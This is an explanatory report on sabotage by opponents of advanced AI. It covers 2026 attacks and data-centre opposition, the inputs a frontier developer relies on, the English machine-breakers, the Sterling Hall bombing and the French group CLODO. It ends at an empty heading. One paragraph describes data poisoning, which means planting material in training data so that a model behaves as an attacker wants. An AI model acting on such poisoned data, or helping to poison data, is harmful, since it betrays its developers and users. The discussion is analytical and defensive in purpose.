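# Sabotage by opponents of advanced AI: cases, threats and defences

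## Who opposes advanced AI and what AI development depends on

Sabotage is deliberately damaging or disrupting equipment, supplies, data or work to stop or slow an activity. People have used it against new technology since at least the early nineteenth century, when English textile workers broke the machines that threatened their wages. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a recent target. In April 2026 someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had backed a data centre, and left a note reading "no data centers". A federal complaint alleges that days later a 20-year-old man threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports both cases. Such attackers are very few compared with the millions of people who object to AI,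 or to the buildings that house it, by voting, petitioning, suing and speaking at planning meetings.

### Four kinds of opposition

Opponents of AI act in four broad ways. Lawful campaigning includes marches, lawsuits, ballot measures and testimony at public hearings. Peaceful civil disobedience means breaking a law openly and without force, usually expecting arrest, as when protesters sit in front of a gate. Damage to property ranges from graffiti to arson. Violence against people includes assault, shooting and the firebombing of an occupied home, even if nobody is hurt.

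Some acts are hard to classify. American activists have stopped driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, which disrupts the sensors. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026), a briefing from a security research organisation, treats this "coning" both as sabotage and as an established protest tactic. Coning stops the car without damaging it, so it is closer to civil disobedience than to arson. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) notes that journalists sometimes write of "physical violence" when the harm is to property. Its examples are activists who threw acid-filled balloons at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam, and others who vandalised Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal. The distinction matters because vandalism and shooting at an occupied house call for different charges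 and different defences.

Few people in any of these groups hold what scholars call anti-technology extremism, the belief that modern technology as a system is an existential threat and must be destroyed through violence. Criticism of technology alone does not qualify, however sweeping. Abrams (2026), in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, cites Mauro Lubrano, whose book *Stop the Machines* traces this extremism through political camps that otherwise have little in common. Two related ideologies are insurrectionary anarchism, which favours immediate attacks by small independent cells over building mass organisations, and eco-extremism, which justifies violence against people and property in the name of wild nature. Propaganda of the deed is the old anarchist idea of carrying out an attack to set an example that others will follow. A lone actor plans and carries out an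 attack without direction from a group, though they may well have picked up ideas from one.

### The size of lawful opposition

The best-documented lawful opposition is the American fight over data centres, which house the servers that companies use to train and run AI models. In August 2026 a Heatmap survey found that 75 per cent of the public opposed data centre development in their communities (The New Republic, *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban*, 2026). A later Heatmap poll put opposition at 71 per cent (Schuller, *The Ultimate Arc of Outrage Resources Guide*, 2026). *Data Centers Are Controversial, But It’s Not Stopping Construction* (Goreham, 2026), an opinion piece in favour of building, cites an Economist/YouGov poll in which 61 per cent opposed a new data centre in their community.

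By contrast, Clark (2026), in *After Playing the Villain in the Midterms, Data Center Operators Regroup*, reported a survey in which 41 per cent of 1,000 American consumers would support a new AI data centre in their region and 27 per cent would oppose one. Salute, which sells services to data centres, published the survey, and its interest in the result is a reason for caution. The wording may also explain part of the difference from other findings, since a region is much larger than a neighbourhood.

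Opposition to a building is also a poor proxy for opposition to AI. In a Gallup poll that appears in The Soufan Center's *As Data Centers Proliferate, Anti-AI Resistance Has the Potential to Turn Violent* (2025), roughly 79 per cent of Americans called it important for their country to have more advanced AI than others. On the other hand, Fortune (2026) reported that only 8 per cent of those who oppose data centres live near one, which suggests that many object to more than noise over the fence. (Few Americans live near one in any case, so the figure does not show that neighbours mind less.)

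On 3 November 2026 voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres. They favoured limits in 40 of them, according to Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement. Across all the measures, 77 per cent of voters rejected data centre development, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Bonatesta lists five full bans and twelve partial ones among 27 measures that voters approved. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) describes many of the rest as narrow limits, either a cap on electrical demand, typically 25 megawatts, or a 180-day pause. Some later accounts overstate the results by calling all 40 moratoriums, or temporary bans.

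Moratoriums had spread well before the election. Legislators filed more than 300 state bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026 and proposed statewide moratoriums in 14 states, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). New York became the first state to adopt one. Goreham counts 249 local moratoriums between January and July. Some places acted with no specific proposal before them. In Independence County, Arkansas, officials who were worried about the local water supply imposed a moratorium through 2031, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026).

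The people behind these results are often new to politics. *How Data Center Organizers Do Their Work, and Where It Goes Next* (Totoni, Gustafson and Jackson, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 participants in local campaigns. The campaigners coordinated in private Signal chats, kept shared archives of meeting agendas and used public records laws to find out where officials were really making decisions. When asked whom they were fighting, they mostly named county officials, developers and neighbours who stood to profit. One said the technology industry was "not really a player at the local level".

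### Where the circulating counts come from

Two figures turn up again and again in writing on this movement: 142 groups in 24 states, and $64 billion of projects blocked or delayed. Both come from Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* (2025), whose research ended in March 2025. (By coincidence, campaigners also held 142 protests across 42 states in July 2026, and the two numbers have nothing to do with each other.)

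Data Center Watch describes itself as a nonpartisan research project of 10a Labs, which S&P Global calls an AI security firm. According to Exponent (2025), a consultancy, 10a Labs does research for AI and technology companies, and large language models and human analysts compiled the report together. Data Center Watch also sells its detailed findings on political risk, which gives it a commercial reason to look hard for opposition. This is not evidence that its counts are inflated, but its definitions are worth checking.

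Data Center Watch defines opposition broadly. It counts any group that tries to obstruct data centres or the power lines that supply them, lobbies for stricter rules or taxes on them, or fights new power plants in ways that could hinder them. Its $64 billion total consists of $18 billion in blocked projects and $46 billion in delayed ones. A $14 billion scheme in Arizona makes up almost four-fifths of the blocked total, and a $24.7 billion scheme in Virginia makes up more than half of the delayed total. The Arizona developer withdrew its scheme in May 2024 and announced a similar one nearby three months later, but the tracker's rules treat the second as a separate project, so the first still counts as blocked. Data Center Watch warns that attributing delays to opposition alone is an oversimplification, because permits, power supply and markets also hold projects up.

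The public sees the later totals mainly in free summaries and press coverage. Fortune (2026) gave the number of groups at the end of 2025 and in March 2026. PYMNTS's *Community Resistance Emerges as Major Obstacle to US Data Center Expansion* (2026) gave the total for 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) gave the figures for the second quarter of 2026.

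| Period | Opposition groups | Projects blocked or delayed | Estimated value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To March 2025 | 142 | 16 | $64 billion | Data Center Watch |
| April to June 2025 | 188 | 20 | $100 billion | S&P Global |
| All of 2025 | 396 at year's end | – | $156 billion | Fortune, PYMNTS |
| January to March 2026 | 833 | 75 | $130 billion | Fortune, Data Center Watch |
| April to June 2026 | 843 | 45 | $68 billion | Tom's Hardware |

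Some of the growth in the number of groups probably comes from a wider search, since the first report examined only 28 states. The drop in the spring of 2026 is also hard to interpret. When a county adopts a moratorium before anyone applies, there is no project to count, so the total could fall even as opposition grows.

### What opponents object to

Lubrano groups historical resistance to technology by three fears: for livelihoods, for social bonds and the natural environment, and for human existence. Opposition to AI involves all three, along with grievances about power that fit his categories less well.

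Job loss is the most widespread worry. In a Stanford report that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites, nearly two-thirds of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. Writers, illustrators, voice actors and musicians also complain that companies trained AI on their work without consent or payment and now use the AI to replace them.

Most of the local campaigns are about electricity and water, as residents fear higher bills and water shortages. Data centres use about 5 per cent of American electricity, up from 2 per cent a decade ago, and as much as 26 per cent in Virginia, according to The Soufan Center. Tom's Hardware describes one project that drew 29 million gallons of water over fifteen months before neighbours noticed low water pressure. Mother Jones traces much of the current movement to Memphis, Tennessee, where Black-led groups challenged the pollution from a data centre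 run by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and argued that such facilities tend to be built in communities with the least say.

Some people also oppose AI because of its use in surveillance and war. The Soufan Center's researchers found that ethical objections to AI included surveillance and deepfakes. In a later briefing, they added that the wars in Gaza and Iran have intensified the debate over AI tools that select targets or process intelligence.

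Much of the online anger that the same researchers surveyed is about wealth and power being concentrated in a few hands, and about officials who seem not to care. Polling also shows distrust. Abrams cites a survey by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, in which 15 per cent of Americans said they trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a scholar of political violence, says one source of this frustration is an "accountability gap", in which harm is done through AI but no identifiable person appears responsible.

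Finally, some people fear that AI systems could escape human control and kill everyone, a possibility that prominent AI researchers have also raised. Luccioni and LaCroix are sceptical. They argue that the warnings also serve as marketing, because a company that calls its product dangerous is also claiming that it is powerful. They add that "AI" has become so vague a term that protesters' posters show killer robots beside statistics on chatbots' water use. They are right about the vagueness, which makes it harder to infer a motive from a slogan. Neither argument shows that the people who voice the fear are insincere, however, and the fear is central to the case against the man accused of attacking Altman's home.

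A person's grievance is a poor predictor of which of the four kinds of opposition they will choose. This is one reason critics object to securitisation, which means treating a political or social dispute as a security matter, now that American police have begun to monitor data centre opponents.

### What a frontier developer needs

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Its central activity is the training run, a long computation on many chips at once that produces a model. The chips process enormous amounts of text, images or code and gradually adjust billions of numbers until the model predicts or acts better. These numbers, called the model weights, make up the finished model when the run ends. Engineers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the unfinished model that lets them resume work after a fault. Larger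 models need more data and computing power, as Luccioni and LaCroix note. The belief that larger models are more capable is driving the building boom.

The training run depends on six inputs. Staff come first, because a limited number of researchers and engineers hold much of the knowledge of how to train a large model. They also need access to the systems they work on, which creates the risk that someone with authorised access will misuse it (an insider threat).

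Chips are specialised processors that only a few companies can design or make. Data centres house, cool and link them. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026), an analysis of satellite images, puts the capacity of American data centres at 65 gigawatts in operation and another 58 under construction. New York City's electricity demand peaks at about 10 gigawatts. Builders started work on 8.4 gigawatts in the third quarter of 2026, down from 11.7 in the second, but the pace picked up again in October.

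AI data centres need an uninterrupted supply of electricity, in quantities that strain local grids. Some developers now build gas plants on site to shorten the wait for a grid connection, but neighbours may oppose these plants too.

Training data and model weights are files, so a company can keep copies in several places, whereas a burnt building takes months or years to replace. Spare capacity or copies that take over when a part fails are called redundancy, and how much of it a developer has will often determine whether damage delays its work. Copies do not protect against data poisoning, which means placing material in training data so that the resulting model works badly or behaves as the attacker wants. Poisoning does harm without destroying anything, and the planted material is in every copy of the data.

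### Three questions for every attack

Attacks on technology range from hammers to firebombs, and comparing them requires asking the same things of each.

- Who attacked, and with what resources? Numbers, money, technical skill and inside access all count here, as does the difference between a lone actor and a cell with a supply of recruits.
- What did the attack hit? The answer may be one of the six inputs, or a person or building that merely stood for the industry.
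- What did the attack achieve? Repair costs, lost working time and political effects need separate answers, because an attack can be expensive without delaying anything, and can change policy without breaking much.

The evidence on the last of these is usually the weakest. Attackers have reason to exaggerate what they did, companies may prefer to play it down, and a criminal charge is an allegation until a court rules on it.

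## Machine-breaking in England, 1811 to 1832

Machine-breaking in England came in two main waves. Textile workers known as Luddites broke knitting frames and other machinery between 1811 and 1817, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the Swing riots of 1830 to 1832. Historians have argued about machine-breaking for more than a century, and economists have recently used records of the attacks to estimate whether sabotage slowed the spread of a machine.

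### The Luddites

The first wave began among the framework knitters of Nottinghamshire and neighbouring counties, who made stockings on hand-powered knitting frames. The frame had been invented more than two hundred years earlier, and the knitters depended on it for their living. Many rented their frames from hosiers, the merchants who supplied the yarn and sold the finished goods. The knitters objected to how some hosiers used the frames. These hosiers cut piece rates, hired people who had not served an apprenticeship, and sold cheap stockings cut and sewn from wide sheets of knitted fabric, which lowered the price of properly made ones.

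Small bands went out at night with hammers and broke the frames of hosiers who did these things. They often spared the frames of hosiers who paid the customary rate, even in the same village. They could tell which were which because they worked in the trade. Threatening letters were signed in the name of Ned Ludd, a mythical leader. Lubrano puts the damage at nearly 1,000 frames in the first three months.

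In Yorkshire, croppers objected to the machines themselves. They were skilled men who finished woollen cloth by trimming its raised surface with heavy hand shears, and the shearing frame did the same work with far fewer of them. According to *Machine-Breaking in England and France*, a comparative history, Luddism followed soon after Parliament abandoned protective labour laws dating from Elizabethan times and passed the Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800, which outlawed trade unions. Workers could no longer appeal to the old laws or lawfully organise a strike.

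Shearing frames stood in mills, so attackers needed larger groups and faced armed defenders. In April 1812 more than a hundred men attacked Rawfolds Mill, near Huddersfield. The owner, William Cartwright, had barricaded himself inside with soldiers and a few loyal workmen, and their gunfire drove the attackers off and fatally wounded two of them. Later that month Luddites shot dead another mill owner, William Horsfall, as he rode home. The campaign had escalated to murder within about a year of its start, when Luddites broke machines to punish particular employers.

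Parliament had already passed the Frame-Breaking Act in March 1812, which made destroying knitting frames punishable by death. The poet Lord Byron spoke against it in the House of Lords. The government also sent thousands of troops into the textile districts and paid informers. In January 1813 a special court at York had Horsfall's killers hanged, along with other men convicted over the Yorkshire attacks. Machine-breaking became much rarer afterwards, though it returned in the Midlands before dying out. It is hard to say how much the hangings contributed to the decline, because a good harvest in 1813 also lowered the price of bread.

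### The Swing riots

The second wave came from the countryside. In winter, when farms had little other work, labourers threshed grain by hand, beating it loose from the husks with a flail. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, report that threshing supplied up to half of a rural labourer's winter income. The Scottish engineer Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786. Early models were expensive and unreliable, but after 1810 prices fell and the machines improved. A horse-driven machine raised each worker's output about fivefold, and a water-driven one about tenfold. The machines created no skilled jobs to replace the lost work, since women and boys could tend them.

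Threshing machines affected jobs mainly in winter. *Rage Against the Machines* (Voth and Caprettini, 2017), an earlier version of the same research, estimated that rural unemployment was on average 5.5 percentage points higher in winter than in summer, and that the gap was 2.1 points wider where threshing machines had spread. Summer unemployment was about the same with or without the machines.

Rioting began in Kent in August 1830 and quickly spread. Labourers demanded higher wages, set fire to farm property, drove out the overseers who ran local poor relief, and sent threatening letters in the name of a mythical "Captain Swing". They attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. Many farmers agreed to a minimum wage. The machines were only one cause of the anger. The harvest had been poor, and news of revolutions in France and Belgium was circulating. Enclosure, the conversion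 of common land into private farms, had also taken away the pasture where many labourers used to keep a cow or a few sheep.

Caprettini and Voth use a database of more than 3,000 incidents of unrest across 45 counties, whereas *Machine Breaking*, an encyclopedia entry, gives more than 1,400. The larger count comes from a later project that extended an older list, which may account for much of the difference.

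The army eventually put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, few of which were carried out. According to the encyclopedia entry, the authorities executed 19 people, transported 481 to penal colonies and imprisoned more than 700. Voth and Caprettini think that the return of farm work in the spring of 1831 also did much to calm the countryside.

The riots also had a political effect. The Duke of Wellington's government, under which talks on electoral reform had failed, fell at the height of the riots. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck have argued that the riots helped the Great Reform Act of 1832 to pass, which widened the franchise but did not give farm labourers the vote.

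### Whether the machines caused the riots

Histories of the Swing riots mention threshing machines alongside enclosure and the failings of poor relief. The economists Caprettini and Voth set out to measure how much the machines themselves mattered. No register of the machines existed, so they searched nearly 119,000 issues of 60 regional newspapers for the phrase "threshing machine". They found 549 advertisements from 466 parishes. Some offered a farm for sale or lease with a machine on it, and others were from manufacturers listing their customers. Caprettini and Voth added machines described in official surveys of agriculture, then compared the locations of the machines with those of the riots across 9,674 parishes.

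Riots broke out in 13.6 per cent of parishes with no recorded machine and in 26.1 per cent of parishes with one or more. This does not prove that machines caused riots, because parishes with machines might have differed in some other way that made riots more likely. The comparison could also understate the effect of machines, because farmers who feared their labourers had good reason not to buy a machine.

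Caprettini and Voth used soil type to get round this problem. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and in England wheat was harder to grow on heavy clay than on lighter ground. Farmers on heavy soil therefore bought fewer machines, for a reason unrelated to their labourers' temper. If parishes with heavy soil also had fewer riots, and if soil affected rioting only through the machines, the difference measures the machines' effect on rioting. Economists call a factor used this way an instrument.

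A parish made up entirely of heavy soil had on average 0.034 fewer recorded machines than one with none, after adjustment for population density, the share of people in farm work and several other traits. It also had 0.218 fewer riots. Dividing 0.218 by 0.034 gives about 6.4 riots for each extra machine.

The estimate of 6.4 extra riots per recorded machine is very large compared with the average of 0.3 riots per parish, and the effect of a single real machine was probably much smaller. The advertisements record only a small share of the machines in use. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had an advertisement mentioning one. Each recorded machine therefore represents several unrecorded ones. A plain comparison that does not use soil gives about 0.4 extra riots per recorded machine, though Caprettini and Voth expect that method to understate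 the effect.

The evidence is much stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size. Heavy soil had no noticeable relation to unrest in the years before 1830, when threshing machines were rarer. Nor was it related to spending on poor relief, the mix of occupations or the overall share of land under cereals. Wheat-growing parishes might still have been restless for some reason the data do not capture. But in the earlier version, the economists calculated that such a direct influence of soil would have to make up about three-quarters of its total effect before their result lost statistical significance.

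Caprettini and Voth also found that the association between machines and riots was about three times as strong in parishes far from manufacturing towns as in parishes close to them. It was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the commons. They infer that labourers who could move to a factory town tended to leave, and that those with nowhere to go and no common pasture to rely on were more likely to riot. They call these comparisons suggestive, because the soil method was too weak to use on the smaller groups of parishes.

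### Whether the riots slowed the machines

The historian Eric Hobsbawm, in his 1952 essay *The machine breakers*, thought that the labourers' wrecking of threshing machines in 1830 "seems to have been the most effective of all". In his judgement, the machines never came back on anything like their former scale.

Voth and Caprettini tested this claim in the 2019 revision of their discussion paper. They searched newspapers from eight years between 1832 and 1853 for advertisements mentioning threshing machines or mowing machines, a newer invention that also saved labour. They compared the number of advertisements for each rural parish with the parish's distance from the nearest machine that rioters had broken. To compare similar parishes, they kept only those within 35 kilometres of an attack on a threshing machine, which were mostly in cereal country, and adjusted for how many machines each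 parish had before the riots. A parish at an average distance from a riot later adopted 42 per cent more labour-saving machines than a parish where a riot had occurred.

They found a similar pattern in inventions. In the ten years after the riots, a parish at an average distance from them had a third more patent-holding inventors than an affected parish. This is weak evidence about British invention as a whole, because the comparison excludes parishes close to the main manufacturing centres, where inventors registered three-quarters of the period's patents.

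The result for farm machines is the best available measurement of sabotage slowing a technology, but it is considerably weaker than the work on what caused the riots. Riots were more likely where labourers were poor and had no other winter work. Hand threshing was cheap in those places, so farmers had less to gain from a machine whether or not anyone had rioted. Adjusting for past adoption and other recorded traits removes some of this problem. Differences in soil cannot remove the rest, because soil also affected the demand for threshing machines directly.

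Advertisements are also a doubtful guide to what farmers owned after 1830. A farmer who had seen his neighbour's machine smashed might well buy one and keep quiet about it, which would make the slowdown look larger than it was. Some of the gap may also reflect machines that rioters had destroyed, which could not appear in later sales.

Voth and Caprettini measured a difference in adoption between places over about twenty years. They write that adoption slowed "for decades", but they did not estimate how much later a typical farmer near a riot bought his machine, or whether England as a whole had fewer machines. The national loss was smaller than 42 per cent suggests if makers sold to calmer districts instead, and larger if the riots also deterred farmers far away.

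The version published in a journal in 2020 omits the analysis of later adoption. The authors may have cut it for space, since the journal publishes short articles, but the finding still has less standing than the published one. Machine-breaking plausibly held back the adoption of threshing machines in the worst-hit districts for some years, but the 42 per cent figure is a rough estimate from a draft.

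### Bargaining or revolt

Historians disagree about what the machine-breakers were trying to do, and the answer affects how one judges their success. Hobsbawm argued against a tradition that held they "merely reacted, blindly and gropingly" to misery. Many earlier scholars had sympathised with the workers but assumed that mechanisation was inevitable and that peaceful negotiation would have served the workers better.

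Hobsbawm saw much of the wrecking as "bargaining by riot". Knitters who worked in scattered cottages could not easily strike effectively, because a hosier could always find someone willing to work for less. Breaking the frames stopped the work for everyone and cost the employer money. On this view, it hardly mattered whether a machine was new, and the Midland Luddites could wreck the frames they depended on for a living to get better pay for using them.

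E. P. Thompson argued in *The Making of the English Working Class* that the Luddites had "genuine revolutionary potential", and he placed them at a turning point in relations between workers, employers and the state. Supporters of this reading point to secret oaths, raids for weapons and the violence in Yorkshire. However, much of the evidence comes from paid informers, who had reason to exaggerate the plots, and no general rising took place.

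The bargaining view fits the Midlands better. Machine-breakers there spared the frames of employers who paid the proper rate, which is hard to explain if they were revolutionaries. The view also fits most of the Swing riots, in which crowds asked for a particular wage and often got it. Thompson's view is strongest for Yorkshire in 1812, because the croppers could not bargain over a machine that did away with their trade, and some of them turned to killing. Shearing frames still replaced them within a generation.

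Machine-breakers who wanted higher wages may have succeeded even if every machine was back in use the following year. The number of frames they broke or machines they delayed is therefore a poor measure of what they gained.

### What carries over to AI

The Swing riots put pressure on many small owners. A threshing machine was expensive, especially before 1810, but a single farmer could own one and lease it out with the farm. He lived close to the people it put out of work, and his barns and ricks were easy to burn. He could instead hire the same labourers to thresh by hand. This may have cost him less than it seemed, because the parish had to support its own poor at the expense of local ratepayers such as farmers. A threatening letter could therefore plausibly persuade him to stop using the machine.

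A frontier developer has far more money than any farmer had, and it cannot go back to doing the work by hand. Smashing a farmer's only threshing machine ended machine threshing on that farm, but a developer with enough redundancy could keep working after losing a building. The 42 per cent gap between English parishes is therefore no guide to how long sabotage might delay AI.

The closer parallel is with the county officials, landowners and small developers who decide whether a data centre gets built in a particular place. They live among those affected, as farmers did, and are easier to frighten than a large company. But farm labourers in 1830 had no vote and could be transported for rioting over their wages. Opponents of data centres can vote, and they won nearly all the local ballots of November 2026, so Hobsbawm's account of rioting as a substitute for bargaining applies poorly to them.

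It may apply better to workers who lose their jobs to AI, because a ballot on a building does not help them. Caprettini and Voth think threshing machines were unusually disruptive because they quickly took away the main winter income of a large group of people in particular regions. More recent technologies have tended to displace smaller groups, such as telephone operators, more gradually. It is uncertain whether AI will follow that pattern. If it does not, the English evidence suggests that unrest would be most likely where displaced workers have the fewest other jobs within reach. Voth told the American Economic Association that welfare systems become more important as technology destroys more jobs, because they let society keep the productivity gains without leaving some people to bear too much of the loss.

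## Attacks on computer centres, 1970 to 1983

The people who attacked mathematics and computing centres in the 1970s and early 1980s objected that the centres' work served armies, police forces and large companies, whereas English machine-breakers had mostly attacked equipment that cut their own pay or took their work. In 1970 opponents of the Vietnam War bombed a university building in Wisconsin and killed a physicist who had nothing to do with their target. Between 1980 and 1983 a French group called CLODO burned and bombed computer offices, mostly around Toulouse, with no recorded injuries.

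### The bombing of Sterling Hall

The Army Mathematics Research Center occupied three upper floors in one wing of Sterling Hall, at the University of Wisconsin in Madison. The US Army funded it, and its 45 or so mathematicians had to spend at least half their time on Army research. The director played down its military role, but *The Daily Cardinal*, a student newspaper, obtained the centre's reports to the Army and argued that it was working on specific military requests, some relevant to counterinsurgency in Vietnam. "Army Math" drew many demonstrations. It was a research institute rather than a computer centre, so it resembles an AI laboratory more than a data centre.

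Some opponents of the war had already firebombed several university offices between 1968 and 1970, according to City Cast Madison, a local news outlet. Karl Armstrong, an on-and-off student, had set fire to a building used for officer training. He had also bombed a primate research centre that he mistook for the state headquarters of the military draft.

A stolen van packed with explosives blew up outside Sterling Hall at 3.42 a.m. on 24 August 1970. Armstrong, his brother Dwight and a student named David Fine were later convicted of the bombing, and investigators believe a fourth man, Leo Burt, took part. The explosion killed Robert Fassnacht, a 33-year-old physicist who was finishing work in a basement laboratory before a family holiday. His research had no connection to the centre, according to UW–Madison Physics' *A somber remembrance marks the 50th anniversary of the Sterling Hall bombing*.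 Four other people were hurt, including a patient in the hospital across the street. A former nursing student told UW–Madison News that she had picked broken glass off patients in intensive care.

The damage came to more than $2.1 million. The Badger Herald, another student newspaper, reports that at least 26 campus buildings were damaged and years of research in physics and astronomy were lost. The mathematics centre was scarcely damaged, and the building's other occupants lost far more.

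There is little sign that the bomb changed the centre's work. According to a federal list of research centres, the Department of Defense phased out the centre at the end of the 1970 fiscal year, but that was 30 June, eight weeks before the explosion. The entry probably concerns the centre's formal status, since its staff were still in the building that August.

The effect on the anti-war movement is harder to judge. Some opponents of the war kept bombing: the Weather Underground attacked the US Capitol in 1971 and the Pentagon in 1972. The Wisconsin Historical Society therefore overstates the national effect when it says that the shock of Fassnacht's death brought a sudden halt to violence by protesters and police and calmed the country. The death may well have turned protesters in Madison against bombing, but other things were also discouraging it. Earlier in 1970, three members of the Weather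 Underground were killed in New York when a bomb they were making exploded. Peaceful demonstrations continued until the war ended.

### CLODO's attacks

CLODO stood for *Comité Liquidant ou Détournant les Ordinateurs*, roughly the "committee for liquidating or hijacking computers". *Clodo* is also French slang for a tramp. The group appeared in Toulouse, which had many computer firms and a lively anarchist scene. Opponents of a nuclear power station at nearby Golfech had begun sabotaging the station's contractors there in 1979. Other Toulouse saboteurs gave themselves joke names too, such as P.O.L.I.C.E.

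Two lists of CLODO's attacks agree on most of the targets but often differ by a few days on the dates. One is in Raufer (1988), in *Antidotes*, part of a French collection of studies for police and magistrates who dealt with terrorism. The other is a timeline by sympathisers in *Memory Loss* (CLODO, 2022), a pamphlet that reprints the group's own texts.

| Date | Target | Attack | Reported loss |
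|---|---|---|---|
| 6 April 1980 | Philips Data Systems, Toulouse | Fire; computers and records burned | No figure |
| 8 or 9 April 1980 | CII Honeywell Bull, Toulouse | Fire or explosives; files, disks and a computer | No figure |
| 19 or 20 May 1980 | International Computers Limited, Toulouse | Fire; disks, documents and a computer | About 1 million francs |
| 9 August 1980 | CII Honeywell Bull, near Paris | Failed bombing | None |
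| 20 August 1980 | CII Honeywell Bull, near Paris | Failed bombing (in Raufer only) | None |
| 9 or 13 September 1980 | Cap-Sogeti, Toulouse | Fire or explosives; papers, a computer and a printer | No figure |
| 2 December 1980 | An insurance company, Paris | Fire | No figure |
| 28 January 1983 | Data centre of the Haute-Garonne prefecture, near Toulouse | Bombing | About 30 million francs |
| 26 October 1983 | Sperry-Univac, Toulouse | Fire | Seven rooms damaged |
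| 26 December 1983 | National Cash Register, near Toulouse | Fire | "Major" damage |

The prefecture, the French state's local administration, suffered by far the largest loss. In a letter to a computer magazine, CLODO said the records it had aimed to destroy there included files on offences, stolen vehicles and migrant workers.

One group may not have carried out all ten attacks. In the same letter, CLODO described the prefecture bombing as its first use of explosives, but both lists attribute at least one failed bombing in August 1980 to the group. Either CLODO's claim was untrue or someone else planted that bomb and used its slogans. Someone had already falsely claimed CLODO's work in the name of Action Directe, an armed far-left group, and CLODO sent its first letter to the press in April 1980 partly to deny that claim.

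CLODO's apparent pause in 1981 and 1982 is doubtful because three attacks in 1981 went unclaimed: the destruction of a bank's IBM computer in Toulouse in March, a second attack on International Computers Limited in May, and the bombing of a business school's computer centre in August. CLODO may have carried out some of these, or it may have inspired imitators.

### What CLODO objected to

In its first letter, CLODO called the computer "the preferred tool of the dominant", used to exploit people, keep files on them, control them and repress them. The group explained its thinking most fully in an interview it conducted with itself in August 1983. The French magazine *Terminal 19/84* printed the interview that October, and Maxine Holz's English translation, *CLODO Speaks*, appeared in 1984.

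CLODO's answers are mostly about surveillance and power. The group said it was attacking what computers led to, such as files on individuals, monitoring through badges and cards, and higher profits for employers at the expense of the people they discarded. It claimed, without giving sources, that the army was the most computerised sector and that management and accounting took up 94 per cent of civilian computer time. It also complained that people had turned a mere tool into a "parahuman entity", a demon or an angel, and cited the discussion of artificial intelligence as an example.

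CLODO rejected the comparison with the Luddites. It thought that computers could serve better ends and that it was "stupid to try and turn back the clock". Nor did it see unemployment as a reason to destroy microprocessors, because a less brutal society would use them to shorten everyone's working time. These views do not amount to anti-technology extremism. Raufer, who had no sympathy for the group, includes a similar assessment by Jean-François Gayraud, who wrote that CLODO feared the computer less than how it was being used.

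The attackers also linked their targets to other grievances. Graffiti at CII Honeywell Bull equated the company with EDF, the electricity utility behind France's nuclear programme. After the fire at Sperry-Univac, a message on the wall accused the company of complicity in the American invasion of Grenada, which had begun the day before.

In an interview, CLODO described its attacks as mainly propaganda through action, which means the same as propaganda of the deed. It claimed that the attacks caused "substantial delays", but it also called them pinpricks.

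### Whether its members worked with computers

CLODO wrote in its first letter, "We are IT workers." In the interview, it claimed that its members fought the system every day at work by planting software bugs that would only show up later, and that these bugs cost employers more than the fires did. If this is true, CLODO's members were among the earliest known computer workers to sabotage their own industry, an insider threat that AI companies later began to worry about.

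There is little evidence that CLODO's members worked in computing. To prove that its first letter was genuine, the group described items in the desk of the director of Philips Data Systems. This showed that the writers had been in his office, but a burglar could have described the same items. The attacks themselves needed no expertise in computing. "Anybody can do it!" the group said of setting fire to magnetic tapes. No company publicly identified a bug planted by CLODO. By the group's own account, programmers already spent most of their time correcting errors, so deliberate ones would have been hard to distinguish from the rest. The texts show some familiarity with programming and the computer industry, which makes the claim plausible, but it cannot be checked unless a member comes forward.

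Other computer workers with similar worries chose lawful methods. Computer People for Peace was a New York group, active from 1968 to 1974, that never had more than about 200 members. It published a newsletter and in 1972 addressed Congress on the need to protect citizens from the misuse of computers. CLODO scorned its colleagues, saying that most of them would rather not think about what their work was for.

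### Why nobody caught them, and why they stopped

The police never identified a member of CLODO. They first suspected an offshoot of Action Directe, but nobody has proved a connection. After the prefecture bombing they arrested five people from Canal Sud, a Toulouse radio station that was preparing a series on computerised files, and released them the next day when their alibis held up.

CLODO's way of working probably helped its members avoid detection. The group said it did not recruit and that its members stayed away from political meetings, which would have given informers little to infiltrate. Many other small groups were carrying out attacks around Toulouse, so police had many possible suspects. If CLODO's members had ordinary office jobs, they would have attracted little attention.

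The reason the attacks ended in December 1983 is unknown. In the interview, CLODO expected its future actions to be "less spectacular", so its members may eventually have given up arson for quieter sabotage at work, though two more fires followed within months. Both fires were at computer companies, although CLODO had also named telecommunications as a new field of action.

Some members may have carried on under other names. Raufer's list of attacks by Toulouse anarchists continues until 1985, and by then the targets included a police barracks and venues for the far-right National Front. Others may have feared arrest, because the prefecture bombing was a far more serious crime than burning files. There is no good evidence for any of these explanations.

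### Care and luck

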